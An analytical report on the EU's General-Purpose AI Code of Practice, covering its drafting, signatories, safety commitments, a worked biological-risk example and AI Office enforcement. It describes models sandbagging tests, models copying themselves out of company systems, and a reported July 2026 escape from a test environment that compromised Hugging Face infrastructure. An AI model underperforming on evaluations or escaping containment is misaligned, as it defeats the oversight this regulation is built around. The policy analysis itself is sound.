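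In November 2025 Bertuzzi reported that the Commission wanted to use the code as a testing ground and begin work on standards only after getting feedback from companies that had used it. He expected this to leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. The time EN 18286 took suggests that his estimate is realistic. If the Commission requested a standard in January 2027 and the work took equally long, the citation would come in mid-2030. If the Commission first waited for the two-year review of the code, due by the summer of 2027, the citation would come around the end of 2030.

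As of October 2026, the Commission had still not requested standards for these models, according to the European Parliament's briefing. Article 40(2) of the Act requires it to do so without undue delay, but qualifies that duty with the words "as applicable", and whether the Commission has complied depends on how those words are read. The Commission can read them as letting it decide whether and when such standards are useful. On a stricter reading, they only let it leave out duties that do not suit a standard, such as the duty to cooperate with authorities, and it must promptly request standards for the rest. Even then, a critic would have trouble proving that the delay is "undue", because the Act sets no date.

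The Commission's position is weaker on energy. Under Article 40(2), its request must also ask for documents on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models, and the words "as applicable" do not qualify that part. A Commission slide presentation lists the subject among the topics to be covered, but M/613, which the Commission signed in June 2025, left it out.

A code is a sensible first step towards standards for general-purpose models. The Commission requested the high-risk standards before the law was final and had to replace the request two years later. Standards must also reflect consolidated findings, which are scarce for the newest models, and experience with the code could show which tests are worth standardising. Bertuzzi warned that advances in technology and changes in the law could make the standards less relevant, and a standard begun in 2025 would have been especially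 exposed to that risk.

But the Commission could have tested the code without holding back a request. Under the Act, providers can rely on the code until a standard is published, so experts could have drafted the standard while the code was in use and learned from it as they went. The shortage of experts is probably the stronger practical argument for waiting. JTC 21 was already so late with the high-risk standards that its parent bodies had stopped it from taking on unrelated projects.

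### Who drafted the code

The AI Office launched the process in July 2024 with a public consultation, which closed that September and drew 427 submissions. It then appointed five chairs and eight vice-chairs to lead four working groups. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for his work on deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

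| Working group | Chairs |
|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert |
| Identifying and assessing systemic risk | Matthias Samwald |
| Technical measures against systemic risk | Yoshua Bengio |
| Governance measures against systemic risk | Marietje Schaake |

Three of the four groups dealt only with models that pose systemic risk, although the drafters assumed that few companies would have such models.

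The working groups did not have to reach consensus, unlike those of JTC 21. Participants could comment on drafts, join meetings and answer surveys, but the chairs and vice-chairs decided what to write. They also met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament, who had no vote on the text.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies helped to found, took part in all four groups. Its *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* puts the number of stakeholders involved at nearly 1,000, while the European Commission's questions and answers on the code put it at more than 1,400. The two may have counted differently, for example by including everyone who registered or only those who were active. Either figure makes the process look more collective than it was, because thirteen people wrote the text.

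### From first draft to final text

The chairs published the first draft on 14 November 2024, a few weeks after starting work. They called it "light in detail" and added open questions for readers. Participants had two weeks to comment, compared with twelve weeks for the public enquiry on EN 18286. A second draft followed on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025, with nineteen days for comments.

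The drafts changed considerably in form. The first had 22 measures, which the chairs planned to break down into sub-measures and "key performance indicators", specific signs the AI Office could use to tell whether a company had carried out a measure. One idea was if-then rules, which would require a provider to have certain safeguards in place if its model turned out to have a certain dangerous capability. The indicators would help judge those safeguards.

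By the third draft, the chairs had dropped the indicators and told readers not to expect any in the final version. They strengthened the duty to report to the AI Office instead. That draft had two commitments for all providers and sixteen for providers of models with systemic risk, while the final code has twelve in total.

The number of commitments fell partly because the chairs were merging and simplifying them, so the lower count does not by itself mean a weaker code. Dropping the indicators mattered more. A company can meet a well-chosen indicator without making its model safer, and in a fast-moving field the indicator may soon be out of date. Without indicators, though, the AI Office has to judge many measures case by case. The JTC 21 drafters face the same choice when they decide whether a standard should give a limit or only a method for setting one.

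Interest in the drafts remained high. The survey on the first draft received 354 submissions and the one on the second received 336. The Commission later counted more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops over the whole process. If it counted submissions as the chairs did, at least 480 of them came after the third draft, more than in any earlier round.

The chairs needed more time to deal with the comments, and the code missed its deadline of 2 May 2025. Meanwhile, Gustavo Gil Gasiola noted in Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), companies were pressing the EU to suspend enforcement for two years. The code came out on 10 July, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties took effect. That was hardly enough time for a company to introduce new security measures, for example, and the Commission promised signatories some leniency in the first year.

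Even so, the code was written much faster than the standards. The chairs went from first draft to final text in eight months, whereas the working group on EN 18286 needed 29 months from the Commission's request just to reach public enquiry. The code's drafters had a final law to work from, with a date fixed in it, and could close a discussion without anyone's consent.

### Industry's access to the drafters

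Because the chairs could close discussions, access to them mattered. Besides the meetings of the four working groups, they held workshops for model providers. Corporate Europe Observatory, which had also criticised the membership of JTC 21, complained that these companies were getting privileged access to the people writing their rules.

In the third draft, the chairs stressed that the AI Office had selected them for their independence, "including absence of financial interests", and that they wanted the process to be as transparent and accessible as possible. A chair who owns no shares in a model provider has no financial reason to be lenient with it, but can still be swayed by hearing one side's arguments more often and in more detail than the other's.

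The chairs also needed information that only the companies had, such as how long their safety tests take and which of their security measures an outsider would find hard to copy. The Commission makes a similar argument for industry's large presence in JTC 21. Publishing a record of what the providers asked for in their workshops might have been fairer, because others could then have answered.

The changes to the text do not clearly favour one side. Companies probably welcomed the removal of the indicators, but the final code still gives outside evaluators a role in assessing the most capable models, which Gasiola called controversial. Partnership on AI praised the drafters' response to feedback, but it is not a neutral judge because it found most of its own recommendations in the final text.

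The code was clearly more open than the standards about who wrote it. Anyone could look up the thirteen writers' names and check their backgrounds, which outsiders cannot do for the members of JTC 21.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

The sharpest public dispute was over whether companies that follow the code must look for risks to fundamental rights, such as large-scale discrimination.

The disagreement goes back to the wording of the Act. Spain's compromise text of November 2023 defined systemic risk by its effects on products, capital, services and society. It mentioned national security, public policy and public health, but not fundamental rights. The definition in the December deal included fundamental rights, safety and public security, but kept the condition that the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models.

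*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* raised the question, soon after the deal, of whether this condition would exclude well-known risks of smaller models, even once those risks had become systemic. For example, a modest model can rank job applicants unfairly, so one could argue that the risk of discrimination is not specific to the most capable models. But one could also argue that it becomes a different risk when thousands of employers rely on the same powerful model and all reject the same people.

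The first draft of the code listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The third draft divided the risks into two groups. Providers would have to assess the first group but could choose whether to consider the second, which included risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

In March 2025 eight politicians who had negotiated the Act protested in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They included Brando Benifei, who had led the work for Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the Spanish presidency. They wrote that the deal was never intended to make these assessments voluntary, and that a code could not narrow a law that legislators had agreed. They wanted Virkkunen to reject the code if necessary.

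The negotiators' main legal argument was that the drafters had confused the question of which models are covered with the question of which risks their providers must assess. Under the Act, coverage depends mainly on a model's capabilities. The negotiators argued that once a model is covered, its provider must assess every kind of harm in the Act's definition, including harm to fundamental rights.

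The text of the Act gives some support to both sides. The drafters could rely on the condition that a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, because it is part of the definition of systemic risk as well as the test for which models are covered. But the Act's preamble lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risks from general-purpose models, so it is hard to argue that legislators meant to leave them out. The negotiators' account of their intentions is weaker evidence, because courts mainly interpret the text.

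The preamble to the third draft did include a safeguard, stating that providers would still have to assess and mitigate systemic risks even where the code contained no specific measure for doing so. This would have formally protected the law but made the code less useful, because a company could have signed the code, done everything it required, and still have broken the Act by ignoring discrimination.

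The final text is a compromise. Fundamental rights are among the types of risk that providers have to consider when they work out which systemic risks their model poses. Partnership on AI welcomed this as a response to feedback on the earlier versions. However, the list of risks that every provider must treat as systemic has only four entries:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
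- loss of control
- cyber offences
- harmful manipulation

A provider therefore cannot treat the risk of its model helping someone make a biological weapon as outside the code. Negotiators restored discrimination to the compulsory part of the process, but the provider makes the first judgement and can still conclude, after considering it, that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. Partnership on AI also asked for more guidance on identifying systemic risks, which matters most for risks outside the four fixed entries.

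### The adequacy assessment

Signatories could rely on the code only after the AI Office and the AI Board found it adequate. They did so on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began to apply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.

The Commission mainly assessed whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It matched the twelve commitments to the law, including the duties on documentation, serious incidents and cybersecurity. It concluded that the code met the requirements and would contribute to the proper application of the Act. It also noted that the code would continue to be monitored and could be changed.

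The assessment took 22 days from publication, compared with about three months between the adoption of EN 18286 and its citation. It helped that the AI Office had followed the code through every draft. The code would also have been hard to reject, because a negative finding would have left providers with new duties and no recognised way to show compliance. The Commission would then have had to decide whether to write common rules itself.

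The Office and the Board assessed the code before anyone had used it, so they could judge what it covered but not how well it worked. Only experience can show whether a provider's risk assessment under the code finds the dangers in a model.

### Who signed and who did not

The AI Office opened the code for signature before the assessment was finished. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), dated 17 July, announced that the first list of signatories would appear on 1 August. There was no formal deadline, but the Commission asked existing providers to sign before that date, so they had about two weeks to decide without knowing for certain that the code would pass the assessment.

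The first list had 26 companies, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 there were 21 on the list in European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*:

- **From the United States and Canada:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER
- **Others:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo and Pleias

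Some early signatories, such as Accexible, are no longer listed on the Commission's page. The page gives no reason, though signatories are free to withdraw. Who has signed matters more than how many, because only a few providers have models with systemic risk. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, have not signed.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that it supported AI safety but regarded the copyright provisions as overreach and other parts of the code as harmful to innovation. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Its choice is the reverse of what one might expect from a company worried about the burden of regulation, because the safety chapter is the most demanding of the three.

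Meta, the owner of Facebook and developer of the Llama models, refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Commission maintains that the code adds no obligations and only helps providers meet those they already have.

Each side has a point. The Act requires a provider to assess systemic risks but does not say how, so any code that describes a method will contain details that are not in the law. A code exists to supply such details, and a company that dislikes them can choose another method. But that choice is constrained, because the Commission expects providers that do not sign to explain how their own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with those in the code. Meta, which rejected the code, may therefore have to make this comparison.

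Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported a similar complaint from the US government, which accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" is too strong, since Meta declined and xAI signed only one chapter. But the Commission did offer signatories a simpler way to show compliance and told non-signatories to expect more requests for information.

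A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on models on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). That power covers Meta as well as the companies that signed. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

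## What the code requires of the most capable models

The transparency and copyright chapters of the code contain one commitment each and apply to general-purpose models of any size. Under the transparency commitment, a provider fills in a standard form for each model, with details such as its architecture, training data and energy use, and keeps it for ten years. The provider must give the form to the AI Office on request and normally has 14 days to send necessary information to companies that build on the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide by a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Free and open-source models are exempt from the transparency commitment unless they pose systemic risk. Under the copyright commitment, a provider needs a written policy. Its web crawlers must not bypass paywalls or visit sites that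 European authorities have identified as persistent infringers, and they must obey robots.txt files, in which website owners list the pages that crawlers should leave alone. The provider must also limit infringing output and answer complaints from rights holders.

The other ten commitments apply only to models with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set them out in the 40-page Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, says they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the chapter. They also warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to address this, for example by updating the threshold.

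### The framework

Under Commitment 1, a provider writes a Safety and Security Framework describing how it manages systemic risks across its models. The framework sets out when the provider will run quick tests during development, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards each level of risk calls for, and who is responsible. It must also include an estimate of when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far.

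The provider has to approve the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The Office may therefore not see the framework until about a week before the release. At least once a year, the provider checks whether the framework is still adequate and whether the provider has followed it. The provider can change the framework, but must record how and why.

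Several companies already had documents of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's (2025) comparison of companies' risk governance listed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs before the code was finished, and Meta has one although it refused to sign it. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI outlined in July 2026 how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the code.

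A framework can have all the right headings and still leave a model dangerous. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a framework template based mainly on the chapter, but warned that it did not believe the template was state-of-the-art or would reduce risks to acceptable levels. Each company fills in the template's placeholders, and the safety of the result depends largely on what it writes there.

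The framework must also be "state-of-the-art", which is a stricter requirement in the code than in the Commission's standardisation request. In the code, the term means the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond "best practice", which is the methods that providers of the most capable models accept as the best available. The request's meaning is closer to best practice. A provider that only copies its competitors may therefore fall short of the code. The code's definition suits a fast-moving field better, but compliance with it is harder to check because experts often disagree about where the forefront is.

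### Which risks count

Commitment 2 covers risk identification. Every provider has to treat four risks as systemic:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for example if a model makes it much easier for someone to develop or use such a weapon
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- cyber offence, for example if a model finds software vulnerabilities automatically and so helps attackers to disrupt a power grid
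- harmful manipulation, in which someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers

The provider has to look for other systemic risks itself. It first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on what it knows about the model, on past incidents and on information from the AI Office. It then considers the nature and possible causes of each risk. The chapter lists possible causes, including a model's capabilities, its tendencies (such as discriminatory bias) and its circumstances (such as the number of users or access to other software).

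A risk on the list counts as systemic only if it meets the Act's definition, which requires it to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Suppose a provider finds that long conversations with its new chatbot worsen some users' delusions. Public mental health is one of the chapter's examples, so the provider has to consider the problem. It could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities because weaker chatbots do the same. Or it could conclude that the new model is so much more persuasive that it does far more harm. The provider makes this judgement and describes the process to the AI Office.

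For each systemic risk, the provider then writes scenarios of how the harm could occur. These scenarios specify users, actions and harms to test for, which partly makes up for the model's lack of an intended purpose.

### How the provider analyses the risks

Under Commitment 3, the provider gathers background information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, estimates its probability and severity, and keeps monitoring the model after release. The provider can express the estimate in words, such as "moderate", instead of as a number if it can justify that format as adequate.

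The code requires a model evaluation to measure what it claims to measure, provide evidence of how the model behaves outside the test, and give consistent results when others repeat it. The provider must also try hard to bring out the model's full abilities, which is called elicitation. A model may do badly because the testers gave it poor instructions or too little computing time, or because it refused to answer. It may also recognise the test and underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Testers must be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being tested. If a criminal group could retrain the model or connect it to other software, testing it with a simple set of questions would not be enough.

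The test teams need expertise in the risk itself as well as in AI. They also need suitable access to the model, which can include a version with the fewest safeguards, because refusals could otherwise hide what the model can do. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations, so a company with good reasons could give its testers less time.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. It applies only if the provider foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks apart from negligible differences, and there is no other reason to think it riskier. The second is for a provider that searched early but could not appoint a qualified evaluator, for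 example after a public call open for 20 business days. That provider can skip outside tests but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for similar models saves companies from repeating expensive tests for a small update. Its weakness is that any model released before the code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the "safe" comparison, even if nobody has assessed it under the code. The provider must know enough about that model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

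An evaluator counts as independent if it does not depend on the provider for money, operations or management and is free to reach its own conclusions. The chapter does not specify how much paid work for one company would make an evaluator financially dependent. This could be a problem for small evaluators, which may have only a few possible clients.

After release, the provider must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access for further research, again with an exception for similarly safe models. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

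### Risk tiers and the decision to release

Under Commitment 4, the provider decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. For other systemic risks, the provider can use different criteria if tiers would not be suitable.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at the University of Oxford, argued that defining an unacceptable risk "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept". Risk tiers also simplify later decisions, because a company can agree in advance which precautions each tier requires. Under the code, however, the company that wants to sell the model decides how much risk is acceptable.

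The provider must also leave a safety margin in case the model improves after testing, the tests missed some of its abilities, or users get round the safeguards. The chapter requires the margin to be appropriate but does not specify its size.

A provider may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't find them acceptable, or expects them to become unacceptable soon, it must act before going further. It can add safeguards, restrict access, or withhold or withdraw the model, and must then assess the risks again. A model that reaches a risk tier can therefore still be released if better safeguards make the risk acceptable.

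### Safety and security measures

Commitment 5 covers safeguards in the model and its use. The chapter's examples include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse some requests, filtering its answers and giving access only to vetted users at first. A provider chooses its own combination, but the safeguards must be robust enough against people who try to defeat them. The provider must also take account of how it releases the model, because a filter on its own servers does little good if anyone can download the model and run it elsewhere.

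Commitment 6 covers theft and unauthorised access. A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The provider must set a security goal that names the attackers it wants to keep out. These must include outside groups with resources comparable to about ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million, as well as insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems.

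The chapter does not explicitly require a company to plan for a foreign intelligence service. But the goal has to cover "other expected threat actors" and take the model's capabilities into account, so a company with one of the most capable models would struggle to justify ignoring such a service.

The list of security measures is more specific than most of the chapter. It includes a register of every device that holds the parameters, strong encryption, background checks on staff and isolated environments to stop a model from copying itself. A provider can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

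### What the AI Office receives

Commitment 7 requires the provider to give the AI Office a Model Report. The provider must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, how large its safety margins are, and what could invalidate its reasoning. It must also describe the tests, how it scored them and, where relevant, how the results compare with human performance. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs so that officials can check some of the model's work themselves, and it must provide more if the Office asks.

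The report also covers the provider's plans for developing the model over the next six months, including whether it will use other AI systems to do so. The provider includes any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

The provider must submit the report by the day it releases the model. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can take up to 15 business days longer, but must then send an interim report with its main justification without delay. The Office may therefore receive the full test results three weeks after release. The code does not require the Office's approval before release.

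The provider must update the report when something seriously undermines its reasoning, such as a new tool that makes the model more capable. For its most capable models, the provider must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when it is about to release a more capable one. The provider needs to publish only summaries, and only as far as they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

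### Who is responsible inside the company

Under Commitment 8, a provider must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board assurance that the arrangements are adequate. It must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a culture in which people can challenge risky decisions.

The code describes one division of responsibilities that it presumes to be sufficient if it suits the model's risks. A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees the risks. Executives in charge of research or products manage the risks that their work creates, and another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their risk management. That executive cannot also run research or product development, because someone whose main task is to release a model on time has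 a reason to play down its dangers. An internal audit team helps check the whole system.

Even so, a company could reasonably ask which executives are "suitable" or how much audit is "appropriate". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, tries to answer such questions. It interprets Commitment 8 using the ordinary meaning of its words, the surrounding text, related law and the commitment's purpose. It also compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries. From this it derives priorities for providers and a detailed checklist for assigning responsibilities.

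The report is an example of guidance adding detail after a code comes out. It appeared more than fifteen months after the code and almost three months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, so signatories had to organise themselves without it. It does not change the code's wording. Signatories have agreed to read the chapter in line with the AI Office's guidance on the Act, but it is unclear whether a research report counts as such guidance. A company that ignores the checklist would probably still want a good explanation for doing so.

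### Incidents and records

Commitment 9 covers serious incidents. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm and runs from the day the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
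| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider can send what it knows and add the rest later. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm act legal, describes a reporting template that the Commission has since published.

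In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI informed the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Under the code's wording, if someone stopped a model after it escaped but before it did any harm, the event would probably be a "near miss", which has no reporting deadline of its own. The provider would have to update its Model Report only if the near miss seriously undermined its case that the risks were acceptable.

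Under Commitment 10, a provider keeps detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for ten years after release, so that the AI Office can request them. It also has to keep track of its key decisions on systemic risk and its reasons for choosing particular methods.

### A model close to a biological tier

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could help people with no training in biology do dangerous laboratory work. It gives volunteers harmless tasks that require similar skills. One group can use the internet, and the other can also use a version of the model without safeguards. The company measures "uplift", the difference between the two groups' success rates. Under its framework, Tier 3 starts at an uplift of 20 percentage points, and models in that tier require stricter filters and vetted access.

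Of the volunteers with only internet access, 20% succeed, compared with 37% of those who also have the model. The uplift is 17 points, just below the Tier 3 threshold. With a safety margin of five points, the company has to treat the result as 22 and apply the Tier 3 safeguards. With a margin of two points, the result is 19 and the model stays in Tier 2. The same test can therefore lead to different safeguards depending on the margin the company chose.

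The company still has to justify that margin. If each group had 100 people, the uncertainty from the sample size alone would be about 12 points either way, so the true uplift could plausibly be between 5 and 29 points. Reducing that uncertainty to 5 points would take about 600 people in each group. The AI Office could reasonably ask why a company with a small study had chosen a two-point margin.

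The model is more capable than the company's earlier ones, so the company cannot rely on the exception for similar models and has to look for outside evaluators. Suppose they give the model better instructions and find an uplift of 21 points. The code has no rule for which result prevails. The company has to include their report if it is available and explain whether and how their findings influenced its decision. Ignoring the findings would be hard to defend, because the higher figure suggests that the company's own testers missed some of the model's abilities.

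| Stage | What the provider must do | What the AI Office sees | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Define measurable tiers and justify them | The unredacted framework | Where Tier 3 starts and what it requires |
| Testing | Test thoroughly and seek outside evaluators | Methods, results and samples, in the Model Report | Which tests to use and whom to appoint |
| Acceptance | Apply a safety margin | The margin and the reasons for it | How large the margin is and whether the risk is acceptable |
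| Safeguards | Make the risk acceptable before release | The safeguards and their known limits | Which safeguards to use |
| After release | Monitor the model and report incidents | Updates and incident reports | Whether new evidence undermines its reasoning |

If the company applies the Tier 3 safeguards, it has to test whether they withstand attack and then assess the risk again. It also has to define a Tier 4, because the framework must always contain a tier that the model has not reached.

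The company could instead move the start of Tier 3 to 25 points after seeing the results. No measure in the chapter expressly forbids this, but the company would have to record the change, explain it and send the new version to the Office, which would make an opportunistic change easy to notice.

### Why biological evaluations are hard to compare

*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks. Their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, so the results are hard to compare.

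The choice of baseline alone can greatly change a result. In the example, the uplift is 17 points because the comparison group could use the internet. If that group had only printed textbooks and 10% of its members succeeded, the same model would show an uplift of 27 points and be well inside Tier 3. Two companies using different baselines could both report honestly, and an official who looked only at the uplift would draw the wrong conclusion about which model was more dangerous.

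GovAI also found that evaluations have focused on the standard version that the public uses. They have less consistently covered other arrangements, such as trusted access programmes, which may give vetted users abilities that the provider withholds from others. Outsiders also have little insight into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to worrying findings before and after release.

The report makes nine recommendations, with five priorities for providers:

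- evaluate the biological risks of trusted access programmes
- set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release
- report how well the safeguards work and how well they resist misuse
- tie each capability threshold to a named response
- report biological uplift in a standard format

Several of these recommendations would make existing duties more precise. The code already requires a provider to describe the safeguards for each tier, but only at a high level. A provider might meet that requirement by writing "stronger access controls", whereas naming a specific response would mean stating who loses access and what checks the remaining users must pass. Some of the recommendations also depend on the AI Office issuing guidance or revising the code.

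A common format for uplift would not capture all of the risk, which also depends on the safeguards. Two models with the same uplift could pose very different risks if one company's filters are much easier to defeat. Sudarshan and Righetti (2026) wrote in GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or to compare them across models.

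According to SecureBio (2026), GovAI belongs to a consortium that the AI Office chose to monitor how AI could widen access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. SecureBio is also a member and is developing biological evaluations for the Office. Membership gives GovAI relevant expertise, but also an interest in the Office asking for more evaluation work. The finding about comparability is still easy to believe, because the code lets each provider choose its own methods and baselines.

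### How much to leave to the provider

The strongest reason for flexibility is that nobody yet knows the best way to test these models. If the drafters had fixed a biology test in July 2025, it might have become obsolete within a year, and companies would still have had to run it. The chapter describes finding the most effective methods as "an evolving challenge", encourages providers to develop better ones, and calls for more detailed scrutiny where the risks are greater. The chairs expected later additions and recommended regular reviews of the code, for example every two years, along with continuous guidance from the AI Office and emergency updates in rare cases.

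Early reactions to the final text were favourable. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, predicted that the code would move companies towards safer practices. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Both assessments appeared in the month the code came out, too early to judge how companies would use it.

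The main argument against giving providers so much discretion is that they have a commercial interest in the result. If a competitor set its own Tier 3 at an uplift of 30 points, it could release an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, and probably sooner. That would put pressure on the more cautious company to relax its own limit. The competitor would have to justify its higher limit to the AI Office, but the code contains no figure the office could compare it with.

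Martino Lena (2026) makes the related argument in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that companies present value judgements as technical details. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done the tasks it refused. This may overstate the model's abilities, whereas counting refusals as failures may understate them. Martino Lena accepts that OpenAI's choice is defensible but objects that nothing marks it as a choice about which error to prefer. The article proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which companies make such judgements. Companies would have to explain their decision at each point but could still decide as they wished.

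The criticism is partly right, but the code already requires more disclosure than the criticism suggests. A provider has to tell the Office how it scored its evaluations, so the treatment of refusals should appear in the Model Report. Martino Lena also mentions that OpenAI released Astra even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor. The code lists reasoning that has become less legible as an example of what a Model Report should cover. The proposed list would add consistency, because officials would find the same decisions in the same place for every company.

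Letting companies choose their own test methods is easier to defend than letting them set their own limits on acceptable risk. Companies need room to try new tests, and a standard way of reporting baselines and results would hardly restrict them. More research cannot settle how much additional risk of a biological attack the public should bear, and the people who would suffer from an attack have no say in a company's framework. JTC 21 faces the same difficulty when it decides how much unequal treatment a recruitment tool may produce. The AI Office could propose common risk tiers in a revised code, but any signatory could decline to sign it.

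## How the AI Office uses the code in enforcement

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after those rules began to apply, and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. By early December it had not announced any model evaluations, orders to providers or fines.

### From a request to a fine

Four articles of the Act give the Office its powers, which Christoph (2026) describes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* as steps of increasing severity. Article 91 lets the Office demand technical documentation, Model Reports and other evidence. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a second request if a company does not answer, and a company that ignores both risks a fine.

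Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". "Simple" may be a legal term. Under EU competition law, a company can ignore a simple request without being fined, but it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. Euractiv's description of a second request suggests that the AI Office works in a similar way.

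Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this if the provider's information is not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a formal warning (a "qualified alert") from the Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts. The Office can appoint independent experts to run the tests and can demand access to the model, including its source code.

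Before August 2026, the Commission could get access to models only if the companies agreed. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access while Anthropic was still under pressure to give EU institutions access to its Mythos model. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said at the time that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began.

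Companies were concerned about how officials would use that access. The draft procedural rules covered source code, hosting infrastructure and model weights (the parameters a model learns in training), according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked for stronger rights of defence and better protection for the models. The request for better protection is reasonable, because every extra copy of a model's weights is another that could be stolen. The Office could reduce that risk by testing the model on the provider's own servers.

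The final rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers did. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* lists what the rules cover, including the technical means of access, the selection of experts and the protection of confidential information. A company facing a fine can see the Commission's file and reply in writing to its preliminary findings.

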